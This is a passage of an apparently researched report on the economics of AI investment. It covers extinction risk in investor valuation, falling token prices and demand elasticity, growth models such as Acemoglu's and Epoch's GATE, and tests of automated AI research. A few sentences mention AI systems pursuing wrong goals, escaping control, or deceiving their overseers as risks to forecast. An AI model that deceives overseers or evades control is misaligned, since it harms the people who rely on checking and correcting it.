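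SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, but the fund Situational Awareness may have sold its stake before then, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The fund's filings also omit private holdings and bets against shares. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that after Anthropic's share sale, the fund had about 70% of its portfolio in public companies and 30% in private ones.

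### Why large profits and large harm can go together

The abilities that would make an AI system very profitable for its owners would also make it dangerous if it pursued the wrong goals. Most of the harm would fall on other people, since shareholders can lose no more money than they invested.

Even a risk that most people would find intolerable may barely change the investor's calculation. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years is a hazard rate of about 1% a year. It would reduce the value of the chips in the earlier example from 113.7 to 110.4, still above their cost of 100. If Christiano's "high" meant 30% over three years, the hazard rate would be about 11%, and the chips would not be worth buying. But anyone who expects AI to become that powerful would probably also expect chips to earn more. If they earned 40 a year instead of 30, they would be worth buying even at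 the higher hazard rate.

The choice to buy AI shares also depends on how the same risks affect other assets. Suppose AI shares have a 50% chance of rising to 1.7 times their price, a 30% chance of falling to 0.3 times their price, and a 20% chance of becoming worthless. On average, a dollar of shares becomes 94 cents. If the 20% is the chance of a government halt to AI development, cash keeps its value and is the better choice. If it is the chance of human extinction, cash also becomes worthless in that case and averages 80 cents, so the shares are better. A purely selfish investor therefore has more reason to avoid AI shares over the risk of regulation than over the risk of extinction.

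### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that more computing power will produce systems of this kind. Writing code is only part of AI research, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that researchers may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips. If AI makes coding 50 times faster, a project where coding takes half the time goes only about twice as fast, and one where it takes 80% of the time goes 4.6 times as fast. Both figures are far below the 50-fold speedup in the third quarter of *AI 2027*.

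Aschenbrenner replies that such limits will slow the acceleration without preventing it. Dean also expects experiments to become a growing bottleneck, and assumes that the company raises experiments' share of its computing power from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. Both replies are plausible, but Dean's depends on buying many more chips. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as likely reasons for slower growth. If the doubters are right about revenue, a collapse in financing would probably delay the danger too, but it would not remove it, because installed chips would keep working and might become cheaper to rent.

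Another complaint is that warnings from AI companies are a form of advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that it is powerful. Varun notes that Aschenbrenner's fund owns shares in Anthropic and that his wife is chief of staff to its chief executive, which gives him an obvious interest. But the objection does not fit Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing his shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Safety researchers also dispute the companies' predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 around a 6% chance of coming true. Warnings can also cost a company money if they lead to regulation. A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not make the warning false.

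People's estimates of the probability of extinction have no track record, and someone who accurately forecast chip sales or chatbots may still be a poor judge of whether AI will escape control. Forecasters can partly answer this objection by predicting earlier events that others can check, such as how much AI speeds up research or how often models deceive their overseers. Those predictions would test parts of the argument but not the final probability. An estimate of 0.1% would have no more history of similar events behind it than Hubinger's 10%, and leaving the risk out of an investment forecast in effect treats it as zero.

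## Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers total spending

AI is getting cheaper very quickly. Optimists expect customers to respond by buying so much more of it that total spending rises. Doubters expect customers to keep much of the saving, which would leave developers and cloud companies with too little income to pay for their equipment.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If this elasticity, e, is the same at every price p, the quantity bought is proportional to p^(−e). Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to

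p × p^(−e) = p^(1−e)

If the price halves, spending rises 41% when e is 1.5 and falls 29% when e is 0.5. Elasticities close to one make little difference after a small price cut but a large one after a big cut:

| Elasticity | Change in spending if the price halves | Change in spending if the price falls 13-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −72% |
| 0.9 | −7% | −23% |
| 1.0 | none | none |
| 1.1 | +7% | +29% |
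| 1.5 | +41% | +261% |

People in the industry often call the case where elasticity is above one the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use.

The formula isolates the effect of price. AI models are also improving, and more people are learning to use them, so demand can grow even at a constant price. Rapid growth in use is therefore not enough to show that demand is elastic.

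### Cheaper chips

Lee and Greenbaum consider two ways companies might respond to cheaper chips, such as those cloud companies design for themselves. In their inelastic case, companies need a fixed amount of computing to train and serve a planned set of models, so cheaper chips reduce capital spending. In their elastic case, companies use the savings to train larger models for longer and to offer AI more widely, so total spending stays about the same. This corresponds to an elasticity of about one in the formula.

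Their 2026 forecast puts total spending at $765 billion, including $494 billion for computing equipment. If new chips cut the equipment cost by 30% and the cost of buildings and power stayed the same, each unit of computing would be 19% cheaper. Total spending would then fall to $617 billion if companies bought the same amount of computing, stay at $765 billion with an elasticity of one, and rise to about $852 billion with an elasticity of 1.5.

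Lee and Greenbaum place their baseline closer to the elastic case because they think companies are still using cheaper computing to do more instead of cutting their budgets. The baseline is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate. They say the assumption could stop holding as inference takes up more of the work and companies watch their margins more closely, or as extra computing brings smaller improvements.

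### How fast prices are falling

The best-known price estimate comes from Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about as well for $0.0004 a question.

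The cost of a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because developers can charge a premium until rivals catch up.

This differs from the average price customers pay, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. Model developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Throughout 2025, customers paid an average of about $1 per million tokens that a model read and $2–4 per million that it wrote. The average stayed in that range because customers kept moving to better models. The median capability score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44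 over the year.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured both prices on the same marketplace from February 2024 to October 2026. The price of a token from a model of fixed capability and speed fell 71% a year, while the average price paid per token fell only 17%. Even the 71% decline is much slower than Epoch's, probably because Epoch follows the cheapest suitable model and also counts savings from models that need fewer tokens to answer a question.

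The average price is uncertain. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) notes that prices collected from the marketplace's web pages are list prices, which may differ from what customers paid. Demirer and colleagues also could not see discounts for text a model has already processed. Those discounts matter more for agents because they often reread the same material.

Customers' bills also depend on how many tokens each task takes. Suppose the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens. A question that used 1,000 tokens cost one cent at the old price. If the customer now has an agent work on a problem for an hour and use a million tokens, the task costs $1, which is 100 times as much even though the price per token has fallen 90%.

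### How much more customers use

Customers' use of AI has grown far faster than prices have fallen. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000 times as many. Coding agents and general-purpose agents had become its largest applications by 2026. Combined spending on a typical leading model and its competitors also grew about twelvefold during that model's first year, so the growth in use did not come only from free or very cheap tokens.

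If falling prices had caused all of the growth in tokens, the implied elasticity would be about 19 using the average price paid and about 2.9 using the price for fixed capability. Neither figure is believable as a response to price alone, because OpenRouter was also attracting new customers and models were improving. But Zhang and colleagues found that tokens on OpenRouter grew no faster than Google reported across its own products, so the growth was not limited to OpenRouter.

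Spending per customer has risen too, about ninefold in a year among Anthropic's existing customers. 龙 reports that Uber used up its whole AI budget for the year in a single quarter, which could be evidence of strong demand or a sign that spending will soon hit a limit. A company with a fixed budget buys more tokens when the price falls but spends the same amount, so its elasticity is exactly one. Its spending grows only if managers decide that the additional work is worth a larger budget.

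### Estimates of elasticity

To separate the effect of price from that of quality, Demirer and colleagues studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies often host the same model at different prices. The sample contained 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day. A simple comparison across models gave an elasticity of 0.55, while comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08. Adjusting also for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

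That result describes sales by one host of one model. A customer can switch to a cheaper host without using any more AI, so the elasticity for the whole market should be smaller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts probably do not raise total spending in the short run. They say the response could be larger over several years, since companies need time to decide where to use AI. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response may not reflect customers' choices.

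Zhang and colleagues compared different models instead, using 11,004 weekly observations of 261 model versions. They found an elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical version. This is probably too low, because expensive models may have advantages that the capability scores miss. A seller facing an elasticity below one could also earn more by raising its price, so the estimate is hard to reconcile with how companies set prices. Like the other study, theirs measures how customers divide their purchases among models, not how much AI they buy in total.

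*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic. But it finds that some very cheap, fast models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose sharply. Customers with important tasks kept paying for expensive models, while hobbyists and automated software were much more sensitive to price.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* provides a more direct test. It compares daily use of two OpenAI models before and during a discount that ran from July 27 to August 14, 2026. OpenAI also cut its own prices on July 30, which made the total reduction larger. The last two rows are calculated from the first two and treat the full reduction as if it had applied from July 27.

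| | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Price reduction from July 30 | 60% | 90% |
| Tokens used, compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times |
| Spending, compared with before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched on the same day as Terra and Luna but had no discount at the time, rose only 11%. The discounts therefore explain most of the increase in use of Terra and Luna. But about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other developers. Spending on the two models rose, but the effect on total AI spending was much smaller and could have been negative.

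The price of both models doubled when the discount ended, yet customers used them 38% more per day over the next six days than during the sale. The sale average includes the first days, when use was probably still climbing, but many customers who had tried the models kept using them at the higher price. A temporary discount can raise later demand, an effect that no single elasticity captures, and six days is too short to show how long it lasts.

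### Agents and growth in computing

The strongest argument for rising spending is that agents create new uses for cheap tokens. A company may have agents test every change to its software or read every contract it has signed, which would have been too expensive before. By contrast, a 90% price cut gives it little reason to ask a chatbot the same question ten times. Better models also let agents take on longer tasks, which reinforces the effect of lower prices.

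Token growth on this scale would not require equal growth in spending on chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their basic computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that improvement continued and chips cost the same per unit of basic capacity, companies could run 4.6 times as much agent work for 2.6 times the money. Capital spending would have to rise only if demand for agents grew faster than their efficiency.

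### Price competition and Chinese models

Developers can cut prices because their models need less computing or because they accept a smaller profit on each sale, and the two affect investment differently. Suppose a developer sells tokens for 100 and pays 40 for the computing, then cuts its price by 40% to match a rival without becoming more efficient. With an elasticity of 1.5, revenue rises to 129, but the computing bill rises to 86 and gross profit falls from 60 to 43. With an elasticity of 0.5, revenue falls to 77 and gross profit to 26. Elastic demand would keep the chips in use after either kind of price cut, but would not necessarily make the developer better off.

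Competition among cheaper models has become intense. In July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% but left the price of the most powerful version, Sol, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) says customers increasingly care about price and cites pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Prices for leading models do not always fall. Simon Willison, a software developer who compares AI models on his blog, noted that Google had scheduled two of its Gemini 4 models to double in price on December 1.

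Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but the open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 45% in August 2025 and fell to 25% by December. Many customers evidently valued something the tests did not measure, such as reliability or privacy. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok gives another reason to doubt that open models will take over, arguing that the leading developers' models are also becoming much cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

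The pressure has since increased. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* reports that developers are moving easy and moderately difficult work to cheaper open models, especially Chinese ones, and that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen about 60%. OpenRouter's volume has grown by more than the 2.5-fold needed to offset that fall, but a model developer with large computing commitments would find a similar fall harder to absorb than a marketplace that takes a small fee.

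A switch to open-weight models reduces the revenue of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic more than it reduces the need for chips, because someone still has to run the models. Chipmakers and cloud companies could keep selling computing to whoever runs them, but would suffer later if the developers of closed models could no longer pay for the capacity they had ordered.

### Anthropic's slower growth

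Lower prices directly explain little of Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth, which doubters see as a warning. At the same sales volume, revenue would have grown about 52% without price cuts and discounts, instead of 47%. The cuts may also have brought in some sales, which would reduce their net cost.

Competition from better models is a more likely cause of the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, and an impressive rival from OpenAI. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip and expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter. The marketplace data make competition a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving a model's price raises its market share by about 60%, while improving its capability by one standard deviation multiplies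 its share about fifteenfold. A leading model loses half its revenue share within about twelve weeks, mostly to rivals' newer models.

The slowdown is therefore better evidence that individual developers' revenue is insecure than that customers want less AI. At 47% growth a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. But it matters little to Anthropic's lenders and suppliers whether lost customers stop using AI or move to OpenAI.

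### Elastic demand or a temporary shortage

Sales during a shortage depend mostly on how much suppliers can deliver. Suppose customers want 150 units of computing at a price of 1, but only 100 are available. When suppliers add 50 more, spending rises from 100 to 150 at the same price. An analyst who attributed this increase to falling costs would overestimate the price elasticity of demand. With no shortage, halving the price would then raise spending to 212 if the elasticity were 1.5, but lower it to 106 if the elasticity were 0.5.

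Once supply catches up, chip rents will help to distinguish elastic demand from sales inflated by a shortage. If demand is elastic, rents will fall but customers will rent enough extra chip-hours to raise total rental income. If a shortage has been inflating sales, rents and total rental income will both fall, and owners will have more idle chips. Analysts would need to count comparable chips, because newer ones do more work per hour.

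Customers' total spending on AI would be a better test than sales of any one model, because purchases switched from a rival don't raise the total. A developer could offer lower prices to a random group of customers for a year, which would give them time to find new uses, and compare their spending across all suppliers with that of similar customers paying the normal price.

There are strong signs that computing is still in short supply. Epoch AI says that demand for chips continues to exceed supply, and Anthropic was still paying much more for computing at short notice than under its long contracts. This year's rising sales therefore cannot show how customers will respond when capacity is plentiful. If the price of short-notice computing fell to the level of long contracts, that would be an early sign that the shortage was ending.

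## How soon AI capability turns into economic growth

Cheaper AI raises spending only if customers find work for it, and economists disagree widely about how long that will take. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 2% to US output over ten years. A model from Epoch AI, on its default settings, produces growth of 23% in 2027 alone.

Forecasts like these often treat three dates as one: when an AI system can do a task, when firms use it for that task, and when output rises as a result. Suppose a model can settle ordinary insurance claims in 2026. An insurer still has to test it, connect it to old records and satisfy a regulator, so it might start using the model in 2028. If it keeps its claims staff to check the results, output per hour won't rise until it moves those staff to other work, perhaps in 2030.

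AI researchers usually forecast when AI will reach a given capability. AI companies' revenue depends on how much customers use AI, and national income depends on how much the economy produces. The delay between capability and use matters most to investors, because in the earlier example a one-year delay was enough to turn a profit into a loss.

Measured output per hour can fall when firms first adopt AI, because they spend many hours training staff and redesigning work, and statisticians don't count the results as output. It rises later, when the benefits arrive. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

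### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu used a standard result from growth accounting. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy times the saving on each:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × share profitable to automate × cost saving

Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 19.9% of work, based on ratings of which job tasks language models could speed up. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. Two studies of early AI assistants, in writing and customer support, suggested an average labor saving of 27%. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the work, so total cost would fall by about 14.4%.

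0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He thought this might be too high because the studies he used covered tasks that AI can learn easily, so he reduced it to about 0.53%. Output would rise somewhat more than productivity, since firms would also invest more. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put his forecast of AI's contribution to US GDP at less than 2% over the decade.

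Newer AI systems have made two of the three inputs out of date. The 27% saving was measured among people using much weaker tools (an early version of ChatGPT and a customer-support assistant introduced in 2020–21), while agents now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person a day. The 23% figure came from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for a separate system for each use. A general model spreads that cost over millions of customers, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. The 19.9% figure is less out of date, because much of the remaining work is physical or done face to face.

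Anthropic later made a similar calculation from records of how people use Claude. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) attributes most of the difference between this estimate and Acemoglu's to two choices. Anthropic found that Claude sped up tasks by a factor of 9 to 12, and it did not discount for profitability, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. If AI saves about 90% of the time on 18–20% of the wage bill, labor productivity rises 16–18% over ten years, or about 1.6% a year. Anthropic first estimated 1.8 percentage points a year, then cut this to about 1 to account for tasks that Claude fails.

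Even the lower figure is probably too high, because people bring Claude the tasks it does well, and savings measured within a conversation leave out the time spent checking the answer afterwards. But Acemoglu's figure now looks too low. The next table changes his inputs but keeps labor's share of costs the same.

| Assumption | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% |
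| 80% of the affected work is profitable to automate | 2.3% |
| AI saves 80% of labor costs | 2.0% |
| Both changes | 6.8% |
| Both changes, and AI affects 40% of all work | 13.7% |

The last row amounts to about 1.3% a year, which would be a large improvement for a rich country but is far below 20%. No choice of inputs could produce growth that fast, because the formula includes only savings on work that people already do. If AI did all of the affected labor at no cost, productivity would rise by about 10.6% and then stop rising. A forecaster who expects explosive growth has to argue that AI will let the economy do far more work than it does now, or that it will speed up invention.

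### How the GATE model works

Epoch AI built both investment and a growing supply of AI labor into *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It simulates the world economy year by year in a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software. All three increase effective compute, the measure that counts a better algorithm as extra hardware.
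2. Part of the effective compute trains models. Larger training runs produce models that can do a larger share of the economy's tasks.
3. The rest runs those models as "digital workers". Their number in any task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power needed to match one person.
4. Digital workers join human workers in the tasks AI can do, while people alone do the others. Together with buildings and machines, they produce the world's output.
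5. People consume part of the output, and the remainder pays for more chips, research and ordinary capital, which starts the loop again.

The human labor force in the model grows 0.25% a year by default, but the number of digital workers can grow as fast as chips and algorithms allow. Output can therefore grow much faster than in Acemoglu's calculation.

Potlogea and Ho report that, with the model's default settings, economic growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50–70% of tasks. They consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and recommend using the model for broad lessons rather than exact predictions.

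They added three assumptions that slow growth. The first is that companies have less incentive to do research, because they can't charge everyone who benefits from their discoveries. The second is that investors are unsure how far automation can go. The third is that people who lose work to AI can't move to other tasks. With all three, the world economy still grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the most successful East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak.

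The model has no separate delay between capability and use, such as two years for firms to test software. Once AI can do a task, digital workers start doing it as soon as there are enough chips to run them. Adjustment costs limit how fast the economy can add chips and machines.

### Why the model recommends $25 trillion

Under GATE's default settings, optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 60 times the hyperscalers' capital spending that year, which was $416 billion in Vanguard's series.

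The recommended investment is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all of that work, bringing full automation forward by one year might be worth tens of trillions of dollars. In the simulation, an imaginary planner weighs these gains against lost consumption today and chooses the level of investment that makes people best off over time.

The $25 trillion is therefore an estimate of how much investment would be best for society, and it is incomplete because the model leaves out harm from AI. It is not a forecast of what companies will spend. It also doesn't show how much they could invest profitably, since competition could pass most of the gain to their customers.

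Potlogea and Ho tested whether benefits to others could explain the gap between the model and reality. They had the planner treat each dollar of research as if it achieved only ten cents' worth, which barely changed initial investment. When they also added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output. That is still about $16.5 trillion, or 15 times what Goldman's economists expect for AI investment in 2026.

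They take the remaining gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but concede that investors may be accounting for something the model leaves out. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it. Investment in 2025 is one of the few GATE outputs that anyone can already check, and a model that gets it so wrong is a poor guide to how much companies should spend.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backward from the big technology companies' investment to ask how large a productivity boom would justify it. Like estimates drawn from interest rates, the answer would measure investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

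### How much the remaining tasks hold back growth

GATE's results depend heavily on how well the economy can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. For example, a restaurant with unlimited bookkeeping still needs cooks. When tasks complement each other, the tasks AI can't do limit total output, and people spend a growing share of their money on them. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

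The substitution parameter, ρ, sets the strength of this limit. GATE combines the amounts of work done in all tasks, T(i), into one total:

T = (∫ T(i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

The closer ρ is to zero, the more easily one task makes up for another. The default is −0.65, and users can choose anything from −5 to −0.2. The table shows how many times larger the combined total becomes if AI supplies unlimited labor for a third of all tasks.

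| ρ | If displaced workers find no other tasks | If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| −0.65 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| −5 | 1.08 | 1.6 |

With the default value and workers who change jobs freely, total labor input becomes 2.8 times as large. Output rises less because it also depends on buildings and machines, and it would roughly double if those stayed fixed. Doubling output over four years means growth of about 19% a year, which helps to explain how growth in GATE reaches such rates while people still do most tasks. With a value of −5, the same automation adds only 8% to labor input if displaced workers stay idle.

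The default value for how easily the economy replaces one task with another rests on weak evidence. Epoch AI derived it from published elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87, but those elasticities measure how easily the economy replaces labor with capital. Nobody has measured substitution between tasks across the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho say that much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent a growth surge in their simulations, so the parameter affects how quickly growth surges more than whether it does.

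### Criticism from both sides

Economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, and both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Growth that fast would require large gains in nearly every industry, including cleaning and mining by hand, and countries can't expand housing or finish clinical trials at that pace.

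They also objected that GATE applies one value of ρ to every pair of tasks. Washing hair and cutting it go together, while a podcast and its transcript can partly replace each other. For trimming a hedge and driving a bus, it is hard to say what either relation would mean. Economists often make this simplification, as Fradkin noted, but growth in GATE depends on it more than usual.

Their most serious complaint concerns the curve that converts effective compute into automated tasks. Epoch AI assumed the curve's shape and also assumed that AI already does about 10% of tasks at the start. If the last tasks before some threshold need a hundred times more computing power than the curve implies, growth arrives much later. Automating a task may also add little to output. Software now writes most of the podcast's transcript, but Fradkin said that without the software there would probably be no transcript,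 so the automation saved almost no labor.

Other skeptics point out that GATE doesn't include robots or companies with the power to keep prices high and production low. Many AI researchers, by contrast, find the model too cautious. It leaves out AI's effect on invention outside computing, and it doesn't allow AI systems to improve their own software rapidly while hardware and the economy stay much the same. Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence in a growth surge. But these objections don't offset each other in a forecast for 2027, because slow adoption would hold growth down immediately, while faster invention would take years to reach production.

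### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the only part of the process that laboratories control, from the slower work of turning methods into reliable products and persuading people and organizations to change what they do.

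Each stage between AI capability and economic growth has its own limits. Passing a bar exam doesn't show that a model can serve a client, because much of a lawyer's work isn't on the exam. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, hospitals and regulators want evidence from actual use, which they can collect only by starting small and waiting. Employees also need time to learn when to trust the system. On this view, a sudden jump in capability would leave firms with more capability they aren't using and would speed up economic growth only slightly.

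Electricity is the usual precedent. When power stations opened in the early 1880s, factories ran all their machines with belts from one central engine. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign theirs. Many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts. The big change came after 1914–17, once manufacturers could experiment with new methods of production.

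Whether AI follows the same pattern as electricity depends on how much businesses have to reorganize to use it. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants before small electric motors could save them much. An AI agent that reads the same email and uses the same software as an employee might require far less reorganization, and new companies can design their work around agents from the start. Software development already seems to be moving this way. The comparison with electricity is stronger for the many other jobs that depend on physical work, legal responsibility or unwritten knowledge.

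Rapid revenue growth at an AI company doesn't prove that AI will soon raise economic growth. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in a year, much faster than electricity ever spread, but at the third-quarter rate they equal about 0.2% of US GDP. AI could spread very quickly through programming and still take decades to reach most of the economy.

### Evidence from automated AI research

AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it. If that research speeds up enough, AI capability could advance rapidly even if everyone else adopts AI slowly.

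The most direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight open-ended AI research problems and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The person or model being tested chose the experiments, and the same coding agent always ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem.

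The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as an expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically match an expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17. It also cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If the recent trend lasted another year, models would be about 37 times as efficient as the experts, compared with about four times at the earlier pace. But the recent trend is based on less than a year of models, and another measure of the same attempts shows no acceleration. Models have learned to reach good answers sooner, but the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

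The problems also gave quick, clear feedback, which much research does not. Other tests suggest that models are weaker at judging which questions deserve attention. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

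METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial in which researchers spent eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so changing the model alone made them about 1.8 times as fast. The trial covered one task that is easy to score, so the gain on a whole research project could be much smaller.

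When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's timelines model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better research taste alone would make progress feed on itself rose from 51% to 88%. They describe the exercise as naive because it assumes that eight short problems represent research at the leading companies and that the three-month doubling continues.

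These results are good evidence that capability may arrive sooner, but they concern only the first of the three dates. If superintelligence came 1.6 years earlier and firms still took as long to adopt it, growth would also come 1.6 years earlier. The case for explosive growth also requires very capable AI to speed up adoption, by redesigning firms' work, testing its own reliability or running new companies that displace the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect regulators, customers and the physical world to determine the pace of adoption even then.

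### How much firms use AI

AI adoption should rise before output does, so it is one of the better early signs of economic growth from AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Goldman Sachs figures that 龙 reported in June are consistent with this. Only 12.6% of people used AI every day, two percentage points more than a year earlier. Workers estimated that AI had raised their productivity by 2.2%, up from 1.6%. That one-year increase of 0.6 percentage points is roughly eight times the annual gain in Acemoglu's calculation, though workers may misjudge the time they save or spend it on something that adds no output.

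Growth of 20% in 2027 would require most industries to be using AI heavily by now, and these surveys are strong evidence that they aren't. The surveys are less informative about growth in 2030. Counting daily users also misses much of what agents do, since ten engineers running a thousand agents still count as ten people. The amount of work that firms hand over to agents would be a better measure, and token use on OpenRouter has grown far faster than the number of daily users.

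### Company earnings

In the first-quarter 2026 earnings season, about 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity with investors. Only 11% quantified the productivity gain from a specific use, and 2% quantified the effect on earnings. Those last two figures were 10% and 1% a quarter earlier.

Later reports were no more encouraging. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026) describes a jump in corporate AI spending by August without a matching rise in profits. In October, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" outside the big technology companies, according to Lichtenberg's *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (2026). Times of Oman's *US corporate AI spending accelerates, but earnings impact remains limited* (2026) includes a more hopeful forecast that the effect on earnings will become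 more visible over the coming quarters.

A company that had cut its costs sharply would have a strong reason to tell its shareholders, so large savings were probably still rare in the spring. But earnings are a poor measure of growth. If all the firms in an industry save the same amount with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on in lower prices, which would raise output but might not raise profits.

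### GDP and productivity

AI already affects GDP through construction and share prices. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated this effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which do not add to US output. Furman concludes that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend.

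The true effect could be larger. Furman cautions in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it on data from calmer times. Either way, the estimate measures demand. Building a data center employs electricians whether or not anyone later finds a use for the computers, so these figures can't show whether a surge in AI-driven output is coming. If the data center boom and the AI stock gains both disappeared, the figures suggest that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

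Productivity would eventually have to rise if AI capability turned into economic growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate near the bottom of its range over the past two years. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) gives average productivity growth of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since then.

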